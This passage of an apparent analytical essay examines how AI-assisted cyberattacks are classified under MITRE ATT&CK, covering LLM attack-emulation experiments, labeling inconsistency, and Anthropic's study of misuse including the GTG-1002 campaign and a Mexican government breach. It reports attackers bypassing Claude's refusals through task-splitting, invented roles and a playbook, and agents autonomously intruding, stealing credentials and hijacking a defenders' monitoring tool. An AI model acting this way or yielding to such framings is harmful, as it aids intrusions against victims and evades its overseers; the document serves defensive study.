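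The repairs are closer to what an attacker's model would do. When a PowerShell module was missing, for instance, the model could switch to a built-in Windows program that returns similar information. The technique stayed the same but the procedure changed, as with ipconfig. However, the researchers had turned off Windows Defender and other security products to judge the plans alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether any detection would still have worked after the change.

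Balassone and colleagues tested agents that imitated five known groups. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and attacked two simulated networks in 20 runs, against AI defenders that had 30 minutes to prepare. The attackers took over two to 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the company network. In each of the ten runs on the military network, the defenders either held out or reached a stalemate, mainly because that network kept its parts strictly separated. The same emulated group could therefore succeed or fail depending on the network.

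Detection took from eight minutes to more than two hours, and in three runs the defender never detected the attacker. Network scans and repeated failed logins usually triggered detection. These triggers worked for all five groups, but largely because every agent began by scanning the network and guessing passwords. None of the agents encrypted their control traffic or cleaned up their traces, although some of the real groups, including APT29, are known for stealth. A defender who caught the agent imitating APT29 has therefore learned little about catching the real group.

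In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for monitoring computers, and used it to control the machines. No report would have suggested this, and an exercise that replayed a fixed plan would not have revealed the weakness.

Attackers' models have improved since then. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute has built.

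Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues tried to prepare detection rules for variations in attacks. They started with 50 public rules in Sigma, a common format for rules that search logs. For each one, their system looked for related techniques, dropped those that didn't apply to the company's computers, and had a model write new rules using a matching Atomic Red Team command. The system produced 168 to 179 rules, depending on the model, and 89 to 96% of them were valid variants. In a test with Caldera on one Windows machine, at least 94% of the applicable rules detected the attack.

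This is a promising way to fill in missing procedures, but the test was easy. The rules came from a public library of known commands, and the researchers excluded custom and polymorphic tools. They compared the new rules with those of an unaided model, not with the original 50, so the test doesn't show how much the company would gain. It also didn't measure false alarms. Some of the variants cover other techniques. For example, the system moves from a rule for listing user accounts to listing running programs, which doesn't help detect the missed ways of listing accounts.

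None of these studies tested many generated versions of the same procedure against a company's fixed set of detection rules. That experiment would show directly whether detections still work across versions. Cost would hardly be an obstacle, because Hortea and colleagues generated their payloads very cheaply.

### What a pass shows

A missed action is easier to interpret than a detected one. If the team repeats a documented action and nobody notices, the company has a gap and knows where it is. A detected action shows that the log recorded it, the rule matched it and the alert reached somebody. These steps are worth checking regularly because a software update or a changed setting can break any of them unnoticed.

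Defenders are more likely to pass an exercise when they expect the attack. Poireault quotes Clancy as saying that vendors can upgrade their products in preparation for MITRE's test. The upgrades benefit customers, but the results then come from a prepared defender facing known behavior. Analysts who know the date of an exercise will also look harder at every alert that day. On an ordinary day, the same alert would wait in a queue with the false ones. In some of the replays that Moon and colleagues ran, the real alerts never reached an analyst.

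## How threat taxonomies are designed and how consistently they are applied

In an emulation exercise, a company gets credit for a technique if a detection rule labeled with that technique raises an alert. If another analyst would have labeled the rule differently, the company's measured coverage could change without any change in its defenses. How often this happens depends on how MITRE draws its categories and how people apply them.

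### What makes a good classification

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists the properties a security taxonomy should have. Its categories should be mutually exclusive, so that each item fits only one, and exhaustive, so that every item fits somewhere. They should be unambiguous and repeatable, so that different people classify the same item the same way. Practitioners should accept them, and they should be useful, giving some insight into the subject.

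Classifying files by hash does very well on most of these tests, since every file has exactly one hash and any two analysts will compute the same one. It stops being useful when a model writes a new file for each victim, because each category then contains only one file.

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) prioritize usefulness in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, with every item having exactly one value in each. The designer first decides who will use the taxonomy and for what, then adds and removes dimensions until it meets a list of stopping conditions. Dimensions for the archive script might include whether the model wrote the code before or during the attack and where the documents went.

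Howard and Longstaff's scheme has separate columns, including ones for the attacker's tool, the action, the target, the result and the attacker's objective. An analyst who sees a deletion in a log can record the action as "delete" and leave the objective blank. ATT&CK often combines an action and its purpose in one label, which makes the label more informative but harder to assign.

### How MITRE decides what counts as a technique

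Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as designed for a level of detail between broad models of an attack's stages, such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, and databases of individual exploits and malware samples. The broad models don't describe the attacker's individual actions, and the databases usually don't explain who uses an exploit or malware sample, or why. An ATT&CK technique is meant to be specific enough for a defender to connect it to particular logs and countermeasures.

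MITRE weighs six factors when deciding whether a behavior deserves its own entry. The last column applies them to two entries that Strom and colleagues use as an example: deleting files to avoid detection and deleting files to destroy a victim's data.

| Factor | What MITRE asks | Hiding traces and destroying data |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What does it accomplish? | Different |
| Actions | How does the attacker do it? | The same: deleting files |
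| Use | Which groups use it, and how? | Overlapping: one intruder may do both |
| Requirements | What does it need or affect? | Similar, though the files differ |
| Detection | What must the defender record? | Similar: file deletions |
| Mitigations | What would prevent or limit it? | Partly different: backups help against data destruction |

ATT&CK classifies file deletion by the adversary's objective. In the 2020 edition of *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy*, deleting files to hide traces of an intrusion is a sub-technique, File Deletion, under Defense Evasion, a tactic that MITRE has since split. Deleting files to disrupt the victim's operations is a technique, Data Destruction, under the Impact tactic. The same command could serve either purpose, so a log entry that records only that a process deleted a file isn't enough to classify it. An analyst would also look at whose files they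 were and what happened before and after, but would still have to judge the purpose from that evidence.

ATT&CK labels are not purely behavioral, because they can depend on why a program does something as well as on what it does to a system. This has little effect on detection, since a rule can flag a deletion whatever the reason for it, but it matters much more to anyone who counts labels.

MITRE illustrates the six factors with two examples. Process injection, which means running code inside another running program, got its own entry because its variants share a distinctive core and many groups use it. SQL injection, which sends database commands through a badly protected web form, has no entry of its own because defenders detect and prevent all its variants similarly, even though attackers can write the malicious input in many ways. ATT&CK treats it as one way of exploiting internet-facing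 software.

By this reasoning, code that a model rewrites for each victim wouldn't need a new technique either, as long as it does the same thing and the same defenses work. But Strom and colleagues admit that the process is as much an art as a science, and some entries are much closer to artifacts. Rundll32, for example, is a sub-technique named after a single Windows program that attackers use to run their own code.

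MITRE added sub-techniques to ATT&CK in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others covered one narrow behavior. ATT&CK's categories are deliberately not mutually exclusive. Each sub-technique has only one parent technique, but a technique can belong to several tactics, and one action can match several techniques. For example, if malware communicates with its server over HTTP on port 8088, the analyst should record both the protocol and the unusual port.

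ATT&CK doesn't try to be exhaustive. Strom and colleagues draw mainly on public reports, but victims never publish the vast majority of incidents. ATT&CK has also historically had more information about Windows than about Linux or Mac systems. A technique that nobody has reported may therefore have no label. MITRE can add one later, which is part of what Nickerson and colleagues mean by an extendible taxonomy.

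ATT&CK's main strength as a taxonomy is its wide acceptance. MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organizations called it "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy. This is good evidence that people use ATT&CK's labels, but not that they apply them consistently.

### The software and groups beside the techniques

ATT&CK also catalogs the software attackers use, which MITRE divides into tools, such as the Windows utility netstat, and malware. The October 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 971 pieces of software, 182 groups and 61 campaigns in version 20.

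These entries connect artifacts to behavior. A malware family's page lists the techniques the program performs and the groups that have used it. A group's page lists techniques that its members performed themselves and links to the software that performed the rest. Strom and colleagues ask contributors to keep the two kinds of technique separate, so a program's automatic search for passwords goes on the program's page.

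This division is awkward to apply to code generated at run time. A script that a model writes for one victim is too short-lived for its own page to be useful. A contributor could record its actions under the malware that requested it or, if an operator was directing the model, under the group. Either could be reasonable, but the choice changes how many techniques each page lists.

Group entries also depend on other people's classifications. Security companies give the same attackers different names, and the activity behind those names may overlap only partly because each company sees different victims. MITRE lists the related names on a group's page with a reference for each, but doesn't claim that they all describe exactly the same people.

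### Three versions in one year

MITRE updates ATT&CK regularly, and the releases from October 2025 to October 2026 changed more than just the number of entries. These are the counts for Enterprise, the part that covers company networks and cloud services.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Detection strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (October 2025) | 14 | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| 19 (April 2026) | 15 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
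| 20 (October 2026) | 15 | 227 | 479 | 703 |

Earlier versions of ATT&CK gave each technique a paragraph of detection advice and a list of data sources, such as process monitoring. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), version 18 replaced the advice with detection strategies and retired data sources as a category.

According to MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX*, each detection strategy belongs to one technique or sub-technique and usually contains one to three analytics, one for each operating system or other platform. Each analytic lists the logs it needs, down to the event type. ATT&CK version 18 had 691 strategies, the same as the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques, and 1,739 analytics, or about 2.5 per strategy.

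The names of MITRE's detection strategies show that it was thinking about behavior but couldn't avoid artifacts entirely. One strategy for remote access tools has "Tool-Agnostic" in its title, while another is for detecting code injection through mavinject.exe, a specific Windows program.

ATT&CK version 18 had little effect on comparisons of attacks over time, because the techniques kept their meaning. It disrupted comparisons of defenses more. A company that had measured its progress by the share of ATT&CK's data sources it collected no longer had a current list to measure against. Inside Cybersecurity's *New threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework* quotes ATT&CK's lead, Adam Pennington, as calling version 18 the most significant update to the defensive side since 2020 "in terms of breaking things".

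Version 19 of ATT&CK also affected comparisons of attacks. MITRE split Defense Evasion, which had covered both hiding from security tools and sabotaging them, into two tactics that its release notes call Stealth and Defense Impairment. Disguising a program as a Windows component is Stealth, because the security tools keep running but don't notice it, while switching off the antivirus software is Defense Impairment. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that the split follows the attacker's intent and that some techniques appear in both tactics.

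The distinction between Stealth and Defense Impairment is useful because the two behaviors call for different responses. But Stealth took over the old identifier of Defense Evasion, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. The security software company Elastic warns in *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* that a search for TA0005 returns old alerts for Defense Evasion and new alerts for Stealth as if they were one category. This happens because each alert in its product keeps the labels its rule had at the time.

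Suppose a company had 100 Defense Evasion alerts every month. After the change, 55 would belong to Stealth, 35 to Defense Impairment and ten to techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics, such as Execution. A chart of TA0005 would show a sudden 45% drop, although the attackers had done nothing differently. Searching for both the Stealth and Defense Impairment identifiers, as Elastic suggests, would recover 90 of the 100 alerts. The other ten would appear as increases in other tactics.

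MITRE also merged some entries. Disable or Modify Tools now combines Impair Defenses with its sub-techniques for disabling security tools and for blocking the records they rely on. The technique's description in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* ranges from stopping a security program to redirecting event logs. A company that can detect only the stopped program previously had a gap under a separate label, but can now mark the whole technique as covered.

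The number of techniques in ATT&CK can fall without any behavior being removed. The part for industrial control systems went from 83 techniques in version 18 to 79 in version 19 because MITRE turned nine techniques into sub-techniques and created five broader techniques to hold them. Default Credentials, for example, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials.

Adding techniques to ATT&CK lowers a company's coverage percentage even if its detection rules stay the same. A company with rules for 108 Enterprise techniques covered 50% of version 18 and would cover 48% of version 20. Version 20 includes new entries for attackers' use of AI, so any rise in recorded AI activity after October 2026 may be partly due to analysts having a label for it.

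MITRE helps repair some of this. It archives old versions and gives every technique a version number, which goes up by a whole number when the technique's name or scope changes. If another entry replaces a technique, MITRE marks the old one as revoked and names the replacement, so software can translate the label automatically. When MITRE splits a technique, the repair is harder because a person has to decide where each rule belongs. Elastic tells its customers to ask whether the behavior behind each rule avoids detection or disables a control, and two customers with the same rule could answer differently.

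### Naming malware families

Labels based on artifacts have also been inconsistent. Antivirus companies name malware as they find it, often before they know what their competitors have called it. Microsoft called one worm Conficker, while Symantec called it Downadup and Kaspersky called it Kido. The Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization drew up a common naming scheme in 1991, but companies have followed it loosely. A wrong family name also does a company little harm, since its product can block a file without identifying its family.

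A typical label includes the type of malware, the operating system, the family and a code for the variant. Some labels contain no family and only record that the file looks malicious. Researchers who need one name per file have to combine labels from dozens of antivirus engines.

*AVclass* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) automates the choice of a malware family name from antivirus labels. It splits each label into words, removes general ones such as "trojan", and merges aliases, which it identifies as names that nearly always appear for the same files. It then chooses the name that the most engines use. The labels below are invented to show the steps.

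| Engine | Label | Family name | After merging aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trojan.Win32.Bluefin.a | Bluefin | Bluefin |
| 2 | PWS:Win32/Bluefin.B | Bluefin | Bluefin |
| 3 | Trojan.Tarpon.7 | Tarpon | Bluefin |
| 4 | Backdoor.Heron.C | Heron | Heron |
| 5 | Generic.Malware | none | none |

Bluefin wins by three votes to one. Some companies license another company's engine, so the votes may not be independent. AVclass therefore counts identical labels only once. Its best F1 score on collections with known families was about 0.94. The researchers ran it on 8.9 million samples, far more than analysts could name by hand.

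AVclass can reconcile different names for one family, but only if antivirus engines recognize the family. This is a problem for generated code, because signature-based products missed many of the files that Arctic Wolf collected. A vote among engines can't name a file that none of them detects, or one that a few engines flag using only general terms.

It is also unclear whether separately generated scripts form a family. The three archive scripts share no code or ancestor, only similar requests to a model. An analyst could name a family after the carrier program or its prompt, which persist. If the attacker generated the script in a chat window and then deployed it, the analyst may have no such artifact to name a family after.

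### The same activity under different technique labels

ATT&CK largely removes the vocabulary problem because everyone uses the same list of techniques, but choosing among them remains a problem. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. They found that products covering the same technique don't necessarily cover the same threats.

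"How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?" compares the ATT&CK techniques that endpoint detection products assign to the same threat. The products' rules mention 191 threats by name, such as malware families, groups and software flaws, and 37 of these appear in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of the 37, no two products had a technique in common. The products agreed completely on only one of the 37.

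For the nine threats that all three products mentioned, the rules contained 141 technique labels, of which four (2.8%) were common to all three products. For the criminal group FIN7, Splunk's rules listed nine techniques, Elastic's three and Carbon Black's two, with no overlap.

These figures make the labels look more inconsistent than they are. Companies may have written rules for different things that a group such as FIN7 does, and rules for different actions should have different labels. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this. Their comparisons of individual rules are stronger evidence because the rules being compared detect the same activity.

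Attackers can use nslookup, a standard Windows program for looking up internet addresses, to exchange data with their servers. Elastic and Splunk both raise an alert when somebody runs it with certain options, and Splunk's rule just includes one more option. Elastic labels the activity Command and Control, meaning communication with the attacker's server, while Splunk labels it Exfiltration, meaning data theft. An analyst investigating the same command might conclude from one product that the attacker was trying to control the computer, and from the other that the attacker was stealing data.

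The second comparison is clearer because Virkud and colleagues identified a single command that would trigger rules in all three products. The command sends text through a named pipe, a channel that Windows programs use to communicate, and attackers use it to take on another user's permissions. Carbon Black and Elastic label it as Access Token Manipulation. Splunk labels it with two other techniques, one for running commands and one for creating or changing a system process. All three products would have detected the attacker but described the behavior differently.

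Labels can also differ within one product. Carbon Black had two rules for the destructive malware NotPetya that watched for programs started by lsass.exe, the Windows process that handles logins. Any event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one, but only the broader rule had a credential theft label. An analyst could therefore classify the same event differently depending on which alert they opened.

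Companies can label the same action differently without anyone making a mistake. If two techniques fit an action equally well and each company picks one at random, two companies will agree half the time, and three will all agree a quarter of the time. With four suitable techniques, those chances fall to a quarter and a sixteenth. Agreement would be higher if every company listed every technique that fits, which ATT&CK allows. The nslookup rule, for instance, could reasonably have had both labels.

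A MITRE staff member told Virkud and colleagues that the inconsistency might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good. That is a fair point about explanation, because an analyst may learn something from one label that another leaves out. It is a much weaker defense of coverage scores. In a 2020 survey they cite, 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked.

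Virkud and colleagues also show that a coverage score is a poor measure of detection quality. The commercial products had rules for 48 to 55% of techniques, but only about 25% when rules marked as low or medium risk were excluded. No product had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. For 21 of the 53, the researchers judged the known detection methods ineffective, often because of false alarms. Another eight involved activity outside the victim's systems, such as reading a company's social media pages. A vendor could raise its score by adding noisy rules for the 21 techniques, but its customers would be worse off.

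### Turning a written report into labels

Analysts also assign techniques to threat reports, which is how most information reaches ATT&CK. Strom and colleagues try to make this repeatable with a few instructions. If a report says that malware used HTTP but doesn't mention a port, the analyst shouldn't assume the usual port 80. If the report is too vague to identify a sub-technique, the analyst should record only the parent technique. These instructions deal with missing information but leave the choice between two suitable techniques to the analyst.

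A simple way to measure agreement is to divide the number of techniques that two lists share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The incident report that Choi and colleagues examined closely shared 19 techniques with the model's attack plan, out of 56 that appeared in either, which gives about 0.34.

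But this figure counts both real omissions and actions that the plan included under another label. A low score can therefore mean that a model got the attack wrong or that it divided the same actions differently.

A better test would give several analysts and several models the same report, with no attack to plan, and have each list the techniques twice, some weeks apart. Comparing a person's two lists would show how much of the disagreement between people is ordinary variation. Models need the same check because a model can give different answers to the same question. A model could also repeat its own list exactly and still have the wrong labels, so an experienced analyst would have to check some of them.

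Defenders might disagree less if they also labeled behavior at a lower level. The Implementation Catalog from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes the distinct ways of performing a technique and the system interactions each one requires. A calculator determines which of these implementations a Sigma rule detects. Two companies that run it on the same rule should get the same answer, without first having to decide whether someone who ran nslookup wanted to control the computer or steal data from it.

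## A year of AI-assisted attacks classified by technique

Analysts usually label an intrusion using a threat report or the records of the victim's computers. The company that runs the AI model an attacker uses instead has the attacker's requests and the commands the model issued in response. Anthropic used such records to sort a year of misuse of its Claude models into ATT&CK's categories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) conclude that orchestration now sets the most dangerous attackers apart, and that ATT&CK has no technique number for it. If they are right, an analyst could label every step of an attack correctly and still overlook what made it dangerous.

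### From banned accounts to technique labels

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. Guru and colleagues left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures it described, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics. About 1% of the observations came from ATT&CK's separate list for mobile phones.

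That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques. An observation therefore seems to be one technique in one account, however often the attacker used it. If so, an attacker who asked for one piece of malware would get the same label as an attacker who asked for a hundred.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
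| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defenses | 55% |
| Injecting code into running programs | 30% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

These percentages cover only the parts of an attack that people asked a model to help with. An attacker who had Claude write a program and then moved through the victim's network by hand would count under malware development but not under lateral movement.

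The second row includes encoding, polymorphic variants and wrappers that hide a program from security software, which Guru and colleagues describe as ways around signatures. Nearly two thirds of the accounts therefore wanted help evading signatures. The label doesn't separate people who wanted new code for every victim from people who wanted one file encoded once.

### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which has three parts.

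| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation |

Claude grades the attacker's technical skill from the prompts and the record of tool use. APIs and agentic coding tools such as Claude Code get the most interface points because they make attacks easier to automate.

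Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. In one of their examples, an attacker with obvious intent has built working malware but has no known victims. The account might get 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, which add up to 55 but multiply to zero. In the other, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The beginner's intent is close to zero, but the company would still want to know about the exploit.

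This is a sensible choice for deciding which accounts to examine first. The score measures how worrying a case is, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Very different people can also get the same total. An account with 5 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 25 for impact would score 55 as well.

### Which techniques, not how many

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in risk. Technical skill was part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it and compared it with what remained, finding a similar correlation of 0.28.

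The choice of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk nearly as well. Five other techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group: logging in to other machines remotely, using valid local accounts, copying credentials from the operating system, installing web shells and archiving collected data. The archive script from the first section would fall under the last of these. Disguising code and sending targeted phishing emails were about equally common at both ends of the scale.

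That gives some support to classifying by behavior, since a provider could use these labels to decide which accounts to investigate. But ten points is a modest gap on a scale of 100, and most accounts above the average can't have been among the 54. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight per attacker, so accounts that used them may have scored higher partly because those techniques added extra points.

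The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Attackers moved somewhat toward work inside a victim's network. Account discovery, for example, rose by 8.9%, and capability development fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could also have contributed, because better monitoring would record more detail about the most active accounts.

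### GTG-1002

Anthropic attributes a September 2025 espionage campaign to a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers it calls GTG-1002. MITRE counts about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

The attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security testing tools. They connected open-source attack tools to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call other programs. To get around Claude's safeguards, they split the attack into small tasks and gave the agents invented roles.

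Claude Code first scanned the targets' internet-facing services. At one target, it found a flaw that lets an outsider make a web server send requests for them, and used it to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected login keys and tokens, which it used to reach more machines. When it encountered systems it had not been told to expect, it changed its approach without waiting for instructions. It then compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a human directed the final download. VentureBeat reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

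GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more techniques. Guru and colleagues infer that the difference lay in the scaffolding, the code and tools around the model that let it carry out one stage after another. They list three behaviors that have no ATT&CK number: orchestrating a whole attack autonomously, deciding in real time where to go next, and executing steps on an AI's direction with no human involved. They want ATT&CK to cover these by adding categories that cut across techniques.

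### How far the evidence supports the conclusion

Guru and colleagues measured technique counts, skill and interfaces for all 832 accounts, but they didn't report any measurement of orchestration. Their evidence that it separates dangerous attackers from ordinary ones is GTG-1002 and their own reading of the other high-risk accounts. They are also inconsistent about timing. In one place they write that scaffolding "will become" the main difference as more attackers learn to use AI inside networks, and in another that orchestration already is. The prediction seems reasonable, but their measurements don't establish that orchestration is already the main difference.

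That all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK is weak evidence that ATT&CK is complete. The researchers started by extracting tactics, techniques and procedures from the summaries, so anything that didn't look like one probably never became an observation. If an agent abandoned one server and tried another, the data would include a label for scanning the second server but none for the decision to switch. Measuring how much ATT&CK misses would require listing the attackers' actions in plain words first, then matching them to techniques and counting those left over.

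An agent that performs most of an attack also gets high marks both for the model's ability to help with the harm and for consequences due to AI. Guru and colleagues' observation that the attacker with the top score relied most on an agent therefore follows partly from how the score works. GTG-1002 had also broken into government systems in several countries, which would have earned many of the impact points under any method of attack.

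The interface points are less of a problem than they look, because about 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code and most of those got similar interface points. The interface therefore can't explain why GTG-1002 scored so much higher than accounts with as many techniques. Accounts that used only the chat interface had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, which suggests that the interface is worth few points or that those accounts got more points for other things.

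A fairer test would rate each account's orchestration separately, for example by the number of consecutive steps the agent took without human input. The raters shouldn't see the risk score. They could then check whether the rating predicts something outside the score, such as a breach the victim confirmed. Anthropic has the records to do this for its own accounts, but outsiders can't because the company anonymized the data.

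All 832 accounts come from Anthropic, which had detected every one of them. The sample therefore omits attackers who ran an open model privately or split the work so finely that no request looked suspicious. Anthropic also has conflicting interests when it studies misuse of its own product. Reports of successful attacks embarrass the company but also show how capable its models are, and the study presents the company's own safeguards as part of the remedy. These limitations don't make the counts wrong, but they make the 6.5% figure for lateral movement a poor estimate for attackers in general.

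### The same campaign in MITRE's catalog

MITRE and Anthropic have both classified the GTG-1002 attack by technique. ATT&CK version 19 includes it as a campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, with 26 techniques and sub-techniques, compared with 30 in Anthropic's classification. Guru and colleagues give remote login over SSH, exploitation of remote services, and archiving collected data as examples of GTG-1002's hands-on work, but MITRE's list includes none of the three.

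None of MITRE's 26 falls under the Lateral Movement tactic either, although MITRE's summary of the campaign mentions lateral movement. The intruders used stolen credentials to log in to internal databases and other systems. Guru and colleagues call this lateral movement, while MITRE records it as Valid Accounts, which belongs to other tactics. The study's best marker of risk is therefore missing from MITRE's entry, even though the entry covers the study's riskiest account. The two organizations also had different evidence. MITRE cites published reports, whereas Anthropic could read the account's activity.

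Orchestration does appear in MITRE's entry, but in the descriptions beside the labels:

| MITRE's label | What the description records |
|---|---|
| Compromise Infrastructure: Server | Servers that coordinated several tools at once and kept track of the operation between sessions |
| Automated Collection | Claude Code collected and processed data without human direction |
| Generate Content | Claude Code documented each phase of the attack as it went |
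| Exfiltration Over Web Service | A human reviewed and approved a summary before the data left |

The label in the first row fits awkwardly because that technique covers taking over somebody else's server, while the description refers to servers the attackers operated themselves. An analyst who searched ATT&CK by technique would find GTG-1002 among groups that hijack servers. The analyst would have to read the text or notice the campaign's name to learn that an agent ran most of the operation.

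The human approval in the last row also makes GTG-1002 an imperfect example of the missing category. Anthropic's original account, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, has a section on "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". Execution with no human involved, one of the three behaviors Guru and colleagues list, describes only parts of the attack.

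### What MITRE added for AI

Version 19 of ATT&CK, from April 2026, added two techniques for attackers' use of AI. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* covers asking a model for information about a target, such as its staff, technology or business partners. MITRE's example is APT42, a group that used language models to look for official email addresses. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) covers material that supports activities such as phishing and creating fake accounts. It excludes malicious code, which stays under the older techniques for developing capabilities and obtaining AI tools.

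These entries classify separate uses of a model. An attacker who asks a chatbot for a list of employees and then writes to them by hand would get the first label. An agent that found the employees, wrote and sent the emails, and used the passwords that came back would get the same label and several others, but the labels wouldn't show that one agent did it all. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 is the natural place for an orchestration technique, but it has none, so version 19 didn't classify orchestration.

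MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalog of attacks that involve AI systems. One of its techniques, described in MITRE's *AI Agent*, covers attackers who take control of an agent already running on the victim's system and send it commands. That agent belongs to the victim, so the technique wouldn't apply to GTG-1002.

Version 20 followed in October 2026. According to MITRE, it adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks and a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. In the announcement, MITRE doesn't mention orchestration, autonomy, or a new kind of category that cuts across techniques. One of the new techniques may cover part of what an autonomous agent does, but MITRE hasn't announced the change that Anthropic asked for.

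### The Mexican government breach

Gambit Security found the Mexican breach and published its full report in April 2026. According to VPN Central's summary, *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government organizations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. VentureBeat, citing Bloomberg, puts the theft at 150 GB, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexican authorities have denied any confirmed breaches, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster.

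Claude at first refused to help, and objected more strongly when the attacker added rules about deleting logs. The attacker then got past the safeguards by giving it a detailed playbook. Claude wrote thousands of reports for the attacker, listing which internal systems to target next and which credentials to use.

The division of labor in the Mexican case differs from GTG-1002's. Claude recommended the next targets and a person chose whether to act on the advice, although Gambit also found that the attacker used the AI tools to execute commands. MITRE calls GTG-1002 "AI-orchestrated" and the Mexican case "AI-assisted", but ATT&CK has no category for this distinction, so a defender can't filter for one or the other.

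The breach also shows a weakness in relying on one provider's records. When Claude stopped being useful, the attacker turned to ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement and on sorting the stolen credentials. Anthropic's log of that account would lack those requests, and lateral movement requests best predicted a high score in the study. An attacker who divides the work between two companies can look less dangerous to each.

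### Whether orchestration needs a number

Suppose two intruders break into the same company. Each logs in with a stolen password, looks up the network settings, archives documents and sends them out. One is a person who takes three days, and the other is an agent that does it on 20 machines in four minutes. Both intrusions get the same technique labels, but the company could stop the first on day two and would need an automatic response to stop the second.

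The argument against adding a new technique is that ATT&CK classifies actions. According to Positive Technologies' summary of MITRE's approach to version 19, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the underlying actions stay the same. Human attackers have always chained techniques too, and ATT&CK has no separate technique for doing it well. A new technique would also be hard to identify in practice. The company's logs would show that the second intrusion was fast, but a conventional script can also be fast. Usually only the attacker and the model's provider know whether a model was choosing the steps.

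ATT&CK already includes techniques that are hard for victims to detect. MITRE's *Detection of Generate Content* (2026) tells defenders that much of the activity takes place where the target can't see it, and MITRE gives the same advice for Query Public AI Services. ATT&CK could therefore include a technique for autonomous operation even if few victims could ever detect it.

A technique number still seems the wrong way to record orchestration, which is a property of a whole attack, like its length or number of victims. Adding it to a list of steps would put it beside actions it contains. A separate field for each campaign could record how much the agent did between human decisions. This would leave the technique list unchanged and let analysts compare GTG-1002 directly with the Mexican breach. Recorded Future's second scale for AI malware already works roughly like this, and Anthropic's proposal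 for cross-cutting categories could mean much the same thing.

Orchestration may also become easier to recognize, because some attackers now use ready-made software for it. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on responding to machine-speed intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agentic penetration-testing frameworks. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that Chinese-linked hackers have used ARTEX and another platform, CyberStrikeAI. ATT&CK can list such frameworks as software, as it does other attack tools, and defenders can look for any traces a framework leaves in every attack. This would again classify attacks by artifact, and it would miss attackers who, like GTG-1002, built their scaffolding privately.

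## Identifying the adversary from tools and from behavior

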